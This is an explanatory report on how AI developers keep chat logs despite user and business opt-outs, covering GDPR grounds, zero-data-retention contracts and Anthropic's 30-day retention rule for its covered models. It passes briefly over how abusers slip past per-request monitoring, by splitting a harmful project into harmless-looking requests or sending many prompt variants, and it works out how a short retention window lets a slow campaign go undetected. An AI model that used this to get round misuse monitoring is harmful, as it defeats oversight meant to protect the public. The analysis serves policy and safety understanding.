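# When safety monitoring justifies overriding user data opt-outs for AI systems

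## Opt-outs, monitoring logs and the rules that govern them

Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude keep records of users' conversations. They use some of these records to run the product, for example to let users return to earlier conversations, and some to train later models. They keep others for safety, so that they can detect when someone uses a chatbot to write malware or commit fraud, and review the conversation when they investigate.

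The same companies let users and business customers opt out of certain kinds of data storage and use. Opt-outs conflict with safety monitoring when a developer keeps a conversation that the user or customer had asked it not to keep. Banks, telephone companies and website operators faced this conflict long before AI developers did, and courts and regulators have already ruled on parts of it.

### Four kinds of opt-out

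An opt-out is any choice by a user or customer not to have their data stored, used for training or kept any longer. People use the word for four different choices: refusing training on their data, turning off saved history, asking for existing data to be deleted, and arranging zero data retention by contract. A nurse could encounter all four if she uses ChatGPT at home and, at work, drafts patient letters with a tool her hospital built on OpenAI's API (the channel through which other software sends prompts to a model).

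Suppose a user turns off training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company then stops training on her new conversations, although if she rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, the whole conversation may still be used for training. Her chats stay in her account, and authorised staff and contractors can no longer read them to improve models. They may still read them to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support or fix faults, and handle legal matters.

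Next she tries a temporary chat, because she wants no saved history. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the chat won't appear in her history, add to ChatGPT's memory, or be used for training unless she later saves it. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, even though she can no longer reopen the conversation.

She can also delete an ordinary chat. It disappears from her account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists two exceptions: chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from her account, and chats that it must keep longer for security or legal obligations. If she saved a file separately to her library, deleting the chat she used it in does not delete the file.

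Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which a developer does not store a business customer's prompts and outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. She cannot choose it herself, because the hospital has to apply for it and OpenAI has to approve the application. If OpenAI approves, the text of the letters she drafts at work stays out of its monitoring records, but nothing changes for her private chats at home. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sets similar limits. Its *API and data retention* excludes consumer plans from ZDR, along with the ordinary chat interfaces of its Teams and Enterprise plans.

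Despite its name, ZDR allows some data to be kept. Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it, and if its automated systems flag a session as possibly breaking the usage rules, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers (programs that score text for signs of misuse) for ZDR customers, so some record of an exchange remains even when the text is not stored. Its most capable models, which it calls covered models, require 30 days' retention and are not available under ZDR unless Anthropic expressly authorises it. Customers can choose features that fall outside ZDR. For instance, Anthropic's API accepts batch jobs from ZDR customers but stores them for 29 days because the feature cannot work without storage. ZDR does not affect administrative records either, including the API audit logs that OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs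 API for the API Platform* describes, which record events such as changes to users and access keys.

### What a misuse-monitoring log contains

A misuse-monitoring log is a record of prompts, outputs or account activity that a developer keeps to detect or investigate harmful use. OpenAI calls its logs of business traffic "abuse monitoring logs". They may contain the customer's prompts and responses, along with information derived from them, such as classifier scores. A score reveals much less than the conversation it is based on, but it can still mark a customer as a suspected wrongdoer.

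A log of text and scores is of limited use unless the developer can link it to a user. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers consumer services but not API content, lists account details, internet addresses and device identifiers, as well as user content, among the data that OpenAI may process to prevent misuse. These links let a developer see that ten harmless-looking requests came from one account and suspend the right account. A developer can also keep the ability to restore the links after removing them. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company would separate flagged content from the user's ID before training on it, but could reconnect the two to enforce its rules.

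By default, OpenAI creates these logs for API use and keeps them for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if that is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or any third party from harm. A few services are exceptions. For example, OpenAI lists no monitoring retention for audio transcription. Monitoring is separate from training. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, so every business customer starts with training off and monitoring on. Customers who want to keep their content out of the logs need ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, a related control that still lets other product features store data.

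Thirty days is a common retention period elsewhere too. A moderator on Microsoft's support forum, answering De Ieso's *Azure OpenAI* (2025), gave the same period for OpenAI models run through Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* commits the company to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Its developer documentation goes further, stating that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for covered models and features that need storage.

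Flagged content usually goes through several steps before a customer faces consequences. In Microsoft's system, software classifies prompts and answers for harmful content and looks for patterns of abuse across a customer's use. If it finds a possible violation, Microsoft may store a sample of the prompts and outputs in a separate, secured location for automated or human review. If the review confirms abuse above a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* explains that customers typically get a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases. Those who fail to do so may have their access suspended or terminated.

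Until someone reviews it, a classifier's flag indicates only a suspected violation. A nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a sedative may well be flagged, though a reviewer who read the whole exchange would probably clear her. But the flag has effects before anyone clears it. Anthropic's two-year retention period, for example, depends on the flag, not on a confirmed violation. Whether long retention of flagged material is fair therefore depends a good deal on how often classifiers are wrong.

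### The GDPR in outline

Most of the legal terms used in these disputes come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain kept a very similar version after leaving the EU. The United States has no general federal counterpart, so disputes there depend more on contracts, court orders and narrower statutes.

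The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. According to the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles), data in which a code replaces a name is still personal if someone could use additional information to trace the code back to the person. Information falls outside the law only when it no longer allows identification. A misuse-monitoring log that a developer can connect to an individual's account is therefore personal data. The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so the hospital relies on its bargaining power when it negotiates ZDR in a contract. The patients named in the nurse's letters have rights under the GDPR whatever the hospital negotiates.

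Responsibility for personal data is divided between the controller, which decides why and how the data is used, and the processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. OpenAI's Irish company is the controller for ChatGPT users in the European Economic Area. For its commercial API, Anthropic describes itself as the processor, which leaves the business customer as controller. The processor label fits well when Anthropic is only answering prompts, but less well when a developer stores prompts to enforce its own rules, particularly if the customer would rather it did not, because the developer is then pursuing its own purpose.

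A controller needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6*, a summary from a German research institute, lists six: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests. Legal obligation covers processing that a law requires, and legitimate interests covers processing that is necessary for a lawful interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. Neither requires consent. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national regulators sit, gives fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest in *Legitimate interest* (2024). The table sets the four grounds that matter most for chat logs beside examples from OpenAI's European policy.

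| Legal ground | Example from OpenAI's policy | What a user's refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Personalised advertising on the Free and Go plans | The user can withdraw consent at any time, and OpenAI must then stop unless it has another ground |
| Contract | Processing a prompt in order to answer it | The right to object does not apply, but the user can stop using the service |
| Legal obligation | Keeping billing records that financial rules require | The right to object does not apply, and the legal duty prevails over a deletion request |
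| Legitimate interests | Detecting fraud and abuse; training models | The user can object, and OpenAI must stop unless it shows compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims |

Consent is one of several legal grounds for keeping data, so a user's refusal does not by itself make keeping it unlawful. The organisation must show that another ground covers what it is doing. In Europe, OpenAI does not rely on consent for either misuse monitoring or training. For monitoring, it relies on a legal obligation where it has one and on legitimate interests where it has none. A user who turns training off is therefore not withdrawing consent in the legal sense, and the opt-out does not change the legal ground for monitoring.

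An organisation that has a legal ground for processing data must still follow two further rules. Under purpose limitation, it may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one stated when the data was collected. Under storage limitation, it may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. A developer with a good reason to keep a prompt for 30 days needs a further reason to keep it for a second year, and a separate justification for any secondary use, meaning use of a log for anything other than the purpose for which it was kept.

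Article 17 of the GDPR, which the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* reproduces, lets a person demand erasure when the data are no longer necessary for their purpose, or when the person withdraws the consent behind the processing and no other legal ground exists. The Data Protection Commission, the Irish regulator that supervises many large technology companies, lists exceptions in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* for freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. National law can add restrictions. A private company's wish to prevent misuse is not on the list, so a developer that refuses to erase a chat for safety reasons must rely on a listed exception or show that it still needs the data for a purpose with a valid legal ground.

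The right to object, in Article 21, bears most directly on monitoring. A person can object to processing based on legitimate interests by pointing to their own particular situation, and the organisation must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. If the nurse objects, the company must prove that its reasons for keeping her chat override her interests, or that it needs the chat for legal claims. She does not have to prove that keeping it is harmful. The right is absolute for direct marketing but not for security. Most disputes over safety logs that rest on legitimate interests are about whether the company's reasons are strong enough.

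People whose activity is flagged also have a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals allow exceptions where a law expressly authorises such decisions, including for fraud monitoring and the security of a service, but even then the person should be able to obtain human intervention and challenge the outcome. It is unclear whether losing a chatbot account is a significant enough effect to count, though the argument that it is seems fairly strong for someone whose work depends on the account.

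### Five questions for any override

Whether a safety purpose justifies overriding an opt-out depends on what harm the organisation is trying to prevent, what data it keeps and for how long, who reads that data, and what else the organisation uses it for.

The harm that an exception addresses and the data kept under it should be considered together, because a grave and specific harm can justify a narrow exception without justifying a broad one. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the company keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even under ZDR, because American law requires it to report apparent cases. This exception covers only one type of crime and only the flagged images. A developer that keeps whole conversations because of "violations of our usage policy" has more to justify, since that category covers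 far more, from weapons to spam.

Storage periods can differ even within a single log. For flagged business chats, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years but the classification scores for up to seven, presumably because it regards scores as less intrusive. Access also varies. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models from particular customers, after written notice, in one of two ways. Under the first, it keeps content in encrypted logs that no human reviews unless the law requires it. Under the second, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content that the classifiers flag. Both override the customer's refusal of storage, but the customer should normally expect human review of its prompts only under the second.

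Secondary use is the easiest of the five to overlook. In the earlier policy mentioned above, Anthropic said it would not train on users' conversations unless they opted in or reported the material themselves, except that it could use flagged conversations to train models for its trust and safety team. Better misuse detection is a reasonable goal, and it is close to the reason for keeping the conversations. But this is still training on the words of people who had not agreed to it, some of whom had done nothing wrong, so it needs a justification beyond the one for keeping the log.

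## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required customers to accept storage of their prompts and the models' outputs for 30 days. This applied even to businesses whose contracts promised zero data retention. Customers objected through the summer, and Anthropic changed the rule's wording more than once.

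Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and offered it to everyone. It reserved Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, for approved partners. The 30-day retention rule covers both, and Anthropic said it would apply the rule to later models with similar capabilities.

### Who had to accept storage

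The rule changed nothing for most users. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company already kept consumers' conversations for safety purposes, and businesses on standard terms had nothing to configure. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought access directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services.

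Anthropic wrote the change into its *Service Specific Terms*. A customer that uses a covered model agrees that Anthropic may retain and review its inputs, outputs and "other data regarding Customer's use", and this clause "supersedes" any zero data retention (ZDR) commitment. A customer that still wanted to refuse storage had to stay with older models, whose terms did not change. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), an analysis for corporate security teams, stated that using a covered model voided a negotiated ZDR agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out.

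Customers could limit how much of their data the rule affected. Those who bought directly from Anthropic switched on retention for one workspace and kept zero data retention in the others. To do this on Microsoft's Foundry service, customers needed a separate subscription for the new models.

The change was largest on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), prompts to every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS's systems, and the developer never saw them. A hospital could have chosen Bedrock for that reason alone, without negotiating ZDR with Anthropic. AWS now blocked requests to Fable 5 until the customer changed a setting to authorise AWS to share its data with Anthropic.

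### What Anthropic stored and who could read it

Anthropic stored whole prompts and outputs, and its automated systems checked them for harmful content. At launch, it promised that staff could read a conversation only if those systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read these conversations, using tools that prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading anything.

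Anthropic also recorded every access in a log that reviewers could not alter or suppress. This protects customers against a reviewer who looks at conversations without good reason, provided someone checks the log. Customers could not necessarily check it themselves, because Anthropic offered access transparency logs only to "eligible organizations". It offered customer-managed encryption keys on the same terms.

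According to Forrester, Anthropic also promised not to use the stored data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. That rules out the use that worries businesses most, which is training a future model on their confidential text. Read literally, the promise still allows Anthropic to train misuse classifiers on the data, as its earlier privacy policy did. Forrester listed reducing false alarms among the aims of the retention, and stored conversations would help with that.

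Bedrock customers received conflicting answers about where their retained data would be kept. Anthropic told them it would stay in their AWS environment, but on launch day AWS warned them that it would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". In Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, the security researcher Chris Farris suggested that both statements could be true if the data stayed on AWS's servers and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there, but he said neither company had confirmed this in writing.

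AWS has since changed the arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it now keeps the text in its own systems for up to 30 days, its own staff carry out any human review, and Anthropic does not receive the content. Google Cloud also stores prompts and responses for up to 30 days, in the region the customer selects, but it requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic. The customer's choice of cloud therefore affects which company's employees might read a flagged prompt.

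### How the wording changed

Anthropic published two help pages about the rule, and from the start they gave different retention periods. The retention article gave the period as "30 days", while *Covered Models*, which lists the models affected, gave it as "at least 30 days", with no maximum. Anthropic promised automatic deletion afterwards on both pages, so the difference may be no more than loose drafting. But a lawyer cannot use the second wording to tell a client when a document will be deleted.

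Anthropic later rewrote the retention article as *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). The table compares this version with the launch text.

| Point | Launch wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "for trust and safety purposes" | "to support our safety work" |
| When staff may read a conversation | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled path, "for example" after a flag for "potential harm" |
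| Review tools | No exporting, copying or downloading | No such promise |
| Reasons to keep data beyond 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal requirement | A flag by automated systems or a legal requirement |

The last row matters most. A person normally decides whether to open an investigation, but software applies flags automatically. Under the later wording, Anthropic can therefore keep a conversation beyond 30 days even if no one has looked at it or suspects the customer of anything.

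Suppose a law firm sends 100,000 harmless requests in a month and a classifier wrongly flags one in every thousand. Under the launch wording, Anthropic would delete those 100 exchanges after 30 days unless someone opened an investigation, but the later wording allows Anthropic to keep them. Some could contain a client's secrets, and a firm that handles criminal cases would probably trigger more flags than most.

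Anthropic describes such cases as "rare" in both versions, but customers need a false-alarm rate to judge that. Forrester reported that Fable 5's separate safeguards, which redirect risky requests to a less capable model, activate in under 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. If the flags that extend retention were even a tenth as common, Anthropic would keep a substantial amount of a large customer's text beyond 30 days.

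The new wording may just have described existing practice more accurately. In June, *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) had already reported that Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged content applied to these models too. Even so, the two help pages remained inconsistent. In November, Anthropic still gave a "safety investigation" as the exception on its list of covered models.

The contract clause permits Anthropic to retain and review data from covered models, but does not specify how long it may keep the data or limit who may read it. Anthropic's specific assurances on these points are in help articles, which it can edit more easily than it can renegotiate a contract.

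### The case for looking across many requests

Anthropic's main argument for the rule is that some misuse can't be detected from any single exchange. A classifier that checks each request and then discards it can catch an openly harmful question, but it will miss a harmful project that someone has split into ordinary-looking requests.

Anthropic cites three kinds of misuse: attempts to get past a model's safeguards by sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, state-sponsored espionage, and data extortion, in which criminals steal an organisation's data and threaten to release it. Espionage and extortion campaigns may span many sessions and several accounts.

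If Anthropic discovers a new way around its safeguards, it can also search the past 30 days of logs for earlier uses of the same technique. Classifier scores alone would be much less useful for this, because the classifier that produced them was not built to detect that technique.

Misuse can come through a business with ZDR, even though Anthropic knows and has approved the business, because the person typing may be a customer of the business, a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen access key. The hospital's good reputation is little evidence about someone who has stolen its credentials.

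However, the three kinds of misuse do not all need the same retention window. Someone who sends hundreds of variations of a prompt may finish within hours, so a log of a few days would reveal the attempt. Only slow campaigns justify keeping text for weeks. Detecting misuse across accounts is also harder when the accounts belong to different businesses, because Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) bars the company from combining one customer's personal data with another's unless data protection law permits it.

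### Why the length of the window matters

A longer retention window can reveal a campaign spread across many requests. Suppose someone sends one request a day for 60 days. Each request looks harmless, but a detector will recognise the campaign once it can examine 20 of them together.

With a 30-day window, the log contains 20 requests by day 20, and the detector raises a flag with 40 days of the campaign left. With a 7-day window, the developer deletes one old request for every new one from day 8 onwards, so the log never contains more than seven requests and the detector never raises a flag.

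If requests arrive *d* days apart and the detector needs *k* of them, the log must cover (*k* − 1) × *d* + 1 days. In the example that comes to 20 days, so a 20-day window would have worked as well as a 30-day one. If the same person sent a request every second day, the log would need to cover 39 days. A 30-day log would contain only 15 requests, so the detector would fail.

A developer could also improve the detector instead of lengthening the window. A detector that needed only seven related requests would work with a 7-day log, although it would probably flag more innocent people, such as a student who asks about network security every evening for a week. Another option is to delete the text after seven days and keep the classifier scores for longer. This works only if each request looks at least slightly suspicious by itself, and Anthropic's argument depends on cases where each one looks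 entirely innocent.

### The evidence for 30 days

The example supports keeping a log for some time, but it doesn't establish that 30 days is the right period. That depends on how slowly real campaigns unfold. The most useful figure would be the age of the oldest request that Anthropic needed in order to recognise each campaign it has caught. If ten days of text was nearly always enough, keeping it for 30 would be hard to justify.

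Anthropic argues for a retention window in its help articles but gives no figures of this kind. At launch, it referred customers to a technical white paper for its threat model and privacy controls. Forrester said the paper covered how Anthropic uses the data, what safeguards apply and when it keeps data for longer. By the autumn, Anthropic had removed the link to the paper from its retention article.

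Other companies' practices are also inconclusive. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only what a classifier has flagged. This suggests that a less intrusive method is workable, although it would miss campaigns whose individual requests are never flagged. Google Cloud, by contrast, logs all traffic to Fable, Mythos and several OpenAI models. For its own ordinary models, it logs prompts only after its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and may then keep them for up to 90 days.

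Thirty days was already a common retention period before these models existed, so Anthropic may have adopted the convention instead of calculating a figure. A conventional period can still be reasonable, but being common is not enough to satisfy the GDPR's storage limitation rule.

### When a processor keeps data for its own purpose

The rule also raises the question of who is legally responsible for the log. As the processor for its business customers, Anthropic promises in its data processing addendum to handle their personal data only to provide or maintain its services and on their documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. But a customer with ZDR had instructed Anthropic to store nothing.

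Anthropic's answer is that the customer has changed its instructions. Under its service terms, Anthropic processes data "on Customer's behalf" when covered models are used through a cloud platform. In June, AWS likewise told customers that choosing the sharing setting amounted to instructing AWS to retain and share their data. On this view, a hospital that switches on retention has asked for monitoring, and Anthropic remains its processor. The addendum offers some support because it counts maintaining the "quality, security, and integrity" of the service as part of Anthropic's work for customers. It also lets Anthropic keep data after a contract ends if that is necessary "to combat harmful use".

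Article 28(10) of the GDPR is the main obstacle to this view. Under it, a processor that breaches the regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. Legal status depends on who actually made those decisions, whatever the contract calls the parties. Anthropic decided why to keep the text, for how long, and what its systems should flag. The hospital could only accept those decisions or do without the model.

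A supplier does not become a controller just because a customer accepts its standard terms, which cloud customers do all the time. The purpose of the log is a better test. Processors have their own legal duty to keep personal data secure, and a log that helps protect the hospital's records from intruders serves the hospital. Anthropic looks more like a controller when the log helps stop someone from using Claude to attack strangers, because that purpose serves Anthropic and the public, although a regulator could reasonably decide otherwise.

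If Anthropic is a processor and a patient named in the hospital's letters objects, Anthropic can forward the objection to the hospital, as the addendum provides, but the hospital cannot shorten the 30 days. If Anthropic is a controller, it must answer the patient itself, inform patients about the processing, and have its own legal ground, most likely legitimate interests. For medical details, it would also have to meet an additional GDPR condition for using health data, which a company's legitimate interests do not satisfy. The hospital would have to justify passing the letters to another controller.

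Anthropic could avoid an Article 28(10) finding by declaring itself a controller for misuse monitoring and accepting a controller's duties. Under AWS's later arrangement for Bedrock, Anthropic no longer receives the text. But AWS reviews it only because Anthropic requires human review, so it remains unclear whose purpose the review serves.

### The customers' objections

Businesses with duties of confidentiality objected first. On 10 June, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention requirements, because of concerns about customer data and confidential information. *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that staff could still use other Claude models that had zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft was offering Fable 5 to its own cloud customers at the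 time.

For some professions, letting an outside company store client data can be illegal. American healthcare providers must sign a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient records for them. InfoQ quoted a Bedrock customer who had such an agreement with AWS but did not know whether Anthropic would provide one. In Germany, section 203 of the criminal code makes it a crime for doctors, lawyers and others to disclose clients' secrets. Gosign's *Claude Fable* (2026), an entry in the German vendor's model catalogue, rated the model unusable for client data for this reason. The legal risk is real, though Gosign has a commercial interest in such advice.

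Anthropic responded to confidentiality concerns by saying that very few people could read the text and that it recorded each time they did. These measures reduce the chance of a leak but do not help a lawyer who must keep the text from outsiders altogether. Anthropic later published guidance on which configurations healthcare customers could use with covered models under a business associate agreement.

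Stored text can also be stolen or demanded by a court. Farris pointed to the CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can require American companies to hand over data even if it is stored abroad. AWS, Google and Microsoft are also American, so European customers had already accepted some of this risk. The new rule increases it by keeping a month of text, where ZDR would leave little to hand over. With coding tools, that can be a lot of text. One commenter on lebovic's Hacker News post *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* observed that "all traffic" could amount to a company's entire codebase.

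Anthropic addresses the risks of retaining data with encryption, automatic deletion and a contractual promise to report security breaches to customers within 48 hours. Deletion limits how much a thief could take at any one time. It offers less protection against court orders, because Anthropic's rule lets the company keep data longer when the law requires.

Many customers also felt that Anthropic and AWS had broken a promise. An earlier version of Anthropic's service terms stated that its technology gave it no access to customers' content on the cloud platforms. The new version made that assurance subject to the clause on covered models. Farris complained that AWS introduced the sharing setting without warning on launch day, so anyone with the right access key could switch it on before the security team had heard of it.

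Anthropic could fairly reply that it had taken nothing away from existing services. Customers kept ZDR for the models they already used, and storage began only after someone at the customer's company had agreed to it. This is a good answer to a business that is free to choose another model, but a weaker one if the business's competitors are adopting the new model. It doesn't apply to the hospital's patients, because they had no part in the decision.

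Customers had little time to test the rule before Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June to comply with a US government export control directive unrelated to retention. The 30-day rule was still in force when Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Lutkus (2026) in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, a warning to regulated professions on a security vendor's site.

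The pressure continued, and by August Anthropic was preparing an alternative. In The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said the company had been working on it with more than 100 customers. The resulting system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, continues automated monitoring but lets customers control where the logs are stored. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

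## Consumer chats kept after an opt-out or deletion

Businesses could negotiate with Anthropic over its 30-day rule or stay with an older model, but consumers have only the settings that a company offers. Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini all let users opt out of having their chats used for training, hold temporary chats and delete conversations, but each company reserves the right to keep some conversations longer for safety.

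### What Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini keep

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that a deleted Claude conversation disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's back-end systems within 30 days. If the user opts out of training, the chat stays in her history until she deletes it, but Anthropic will not normally use it in future training. If she allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. Anthropic keeps incognito chats, Claude's version of temporary chats, for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*.

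Once Anthropic's software flags a chat as breaking the usage policy, these periods no longer apply, and Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Neither article exempts deleted or incognito chats. Suppose the nurse, worried about a dosing error, opens an incognito chat in December 2026 and asks how much of a sedative would kill a patient. If a classifier flags the question, Anthropic may keep the text until December 2028 and the score until December 2033.

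OpenAI may keep deleted and temporary chats for up to 30 days, or longer for "safety and security reasons", with no maximum period. Its policy gives the example of content or accounts banned for breaking its rules. A ban normally requires more than a flag, because OpenAI has to conclude that the user broke the rules, but the policy doesn't limit longer retention to bans.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) sets the shortest basic retention period, 72 hours. This period applies to temporary chats, and to all chats when the user turns off Keep Activity, a setting that controls both saved history and training. With the setting on, Google deletes chats after 18 months unless the user chooses a different period. Deletion does not remove chats that human reviewers have read, which Google keeps for up to three years.

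Turning off Keep Activity stops human review aimed at improving Google's services, but reviewers may still read chats for safety. It is unclear how long Google keeps a temporary chat after a reviewer has read it. Google says that temporary chats stay "with your account" for 72 hours, but it also says that it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. Both statements would be true if Google kept a copy of the reviewed chat that was no longer connected to the account.

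| User's choice | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns training off | Chat stays until the user deletes it | Chat stays until the user deletes it | 72 hours, because the same setting turns off saved history |
| Uses a temporary chat | 30 days by default | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
| Deletes a chat | Gone from company systems within 30 days | Gone from company systems within 30 days | Gone from the user's activity, but reviewed chats remain |
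| Longest stated period for safety | Two years for flagged text, seven for scores | No maximum | Three years for reviewed chats; no maximum for other data needed for security or abuse prevention |

Anthropic's two-year limit is long, but the nurse at least knows when the text of a flagged chat should normally be deleted. However, Anthropic may keep any chat for as long as it considers necessary to combat violations of its usage policy.

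### Whether flagged chats can still train models

Anthropic's terms allow it to train safety models on flagged chats even if the user has opted out of training. Its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that Anthropic may use flagged chats to improve detection and enforcement, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team", which enforces the company's usage rules.

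Anthropic's exception for flagged chats predates the current opt-out. It appeared in *Data input controls and audit*, a statement Anthropic prepared for the British government when it otherwise trained on consumer chats only with the user's agreement. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that Anthropic had reversed this default in 2025 and would train on consumers' chats unless they turned the setting off. The exception remained, so it now applies to people who have actively opted out.

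This exception to the opt-out has also grown broader. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 with the January version. Under both versions, Anthropic "will use" flagged chats for model improvement despite an opt-out, including to advance "AI safety research". The January version covered content flagged for potentially violating the usage policy, while the July version covers content flagged as harmful or as potentially violating any of Anthropic's policies. Anthropic may now reconnect this content with the user's ID to enforce its terms of service as well as its usage policy.

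Anthropic's documents conflict on which models may be trained on this material. The privacy policy refers to "internal classification and generative models" for trust and safety. But in its notice on model training, Anthropic lists flagged inputs and outputs among its general sources of training data and describes the resulting models as general-purpose. It also says it may use any personal information from those sources at any stage of training. Read literally, the notice allows Anthropic to use the nurse's flagged question to help train the next Claude, even though she has refused that use.

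Anthropic probably intends the narrower reading, since its help article and privacy policy both connect the exception to safety work, but users shouldn't have to compare three documents to find out. In its summary of changes to the privacy policy, Anthropic assured users that they could control whether their conversations improved its models, but they cannot fully control this for flagged chats.

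The other two companies' terms are less explicit. OpenAI mentions no exception for flagged chats when it describes its training opt-out, but it does not rule out using them to train a safety classifier. Google promises not to train its AI models on temporary chats, yet lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" among its reasons for processing Gemini data. Safety classifiers are usually AI models, so Google may leave temporary chats out of that work, or it may interpret "AI models" in its promise as excluding classifiers.

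### Blocking accounts, improving detectors and training Claude

A company can use a flagged chat to block the account, to improve the classifier that flagged it, or to train a general model such as Claude. Each use needs different data, and the justification for overriding a user's opt-out differs for each.

To block an account, the company has to know whose it is. It also needs the text of the chats while it decides whether the user broke the rules and while she can dispute the decision. After that, a short record of the violation and a few identifiers may be enough. For instance, OpenAI removes a phone number from its systems 30 days after a consumer deletes her account, unless it had disabled the account for a violation. It presumably keeps the number then to stop her from signing up again, and it doesn't need her conversations for that.

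To improve a classifier, developers need the text and a correct label, but they rarely need the user's name. Harmless chats that the classifier flagged by mistake are useful as examples of innocent questions that resemble abuse. Training on these corrected examples should reduce mistaken flags on innocent users, such as nurses.

Anthropic can get many of these examples from people who have agreed to training. It introduced the current training choice in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), where it told users that taking part would make its detection systems more accurate and "less likely to flag harmless conversations". If these users supply enough false alarms, Anthropic has little need for the nurse's.

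The case for using refusers' chats is stronger when the abuse is real. Someone who plans to use Claude for fraud has a good reason to refuse to let their chats be used for training, so a classifier trained only on volunteers' chats might miss their methods. Real abuse is also rare, so losing even a few examples could matter. This supports using refusers' chats when a reviewer has confirmed the abuse, but it is a much weaker reason to use every chat that the software flagged.

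Training Claude itself on these chats is the hardest use to defend, because the user has refused it and it mainly benefits the product rather than the safety work for which Anthropic kept the chat. Training is also difficult to undo, whereas a company can quickly restore an account it blocked by mistake. Anthropic warns that when a user turns training off, her data stays in models already trained and in training runs already in progress.

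### The GDPR's compatibility test

Purpose limitation bars incompatible uses, and Article 6(4) of the GDPR sets out how to judge compatibility when the new use rests on neither the person's consent nor a law that permits it. The organisation must consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person;
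- the nature of the data, especially whether it concerns health, other sensitive matters or criminal offences;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

Anthropic could argue that the test does not apply because its privacy policy tells users from the start that flagged chats may be used to train safety models, which makes training one of the original purposes. This argument has some merit, since the GDPR lets a company collect data for several purposes if it states them clearly. But a purpose must also be specific, and "AI safety research" could describe much of what Anthropic does. A stated purpose also needs a legal ground, and Anthropic's policy relies mainly on legitimate interests for preventing abuse.

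If the test does apply, the closest guidance is the EU Court of Justice's October 2022 judgment in *Digi* (case C-77/21). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server fault in 2018. To fix it, the company copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, which it then failed to delete. In 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to the copy and alerted Digi. Digi reported the breach to the Hungarian data protection authority, which fined the company.

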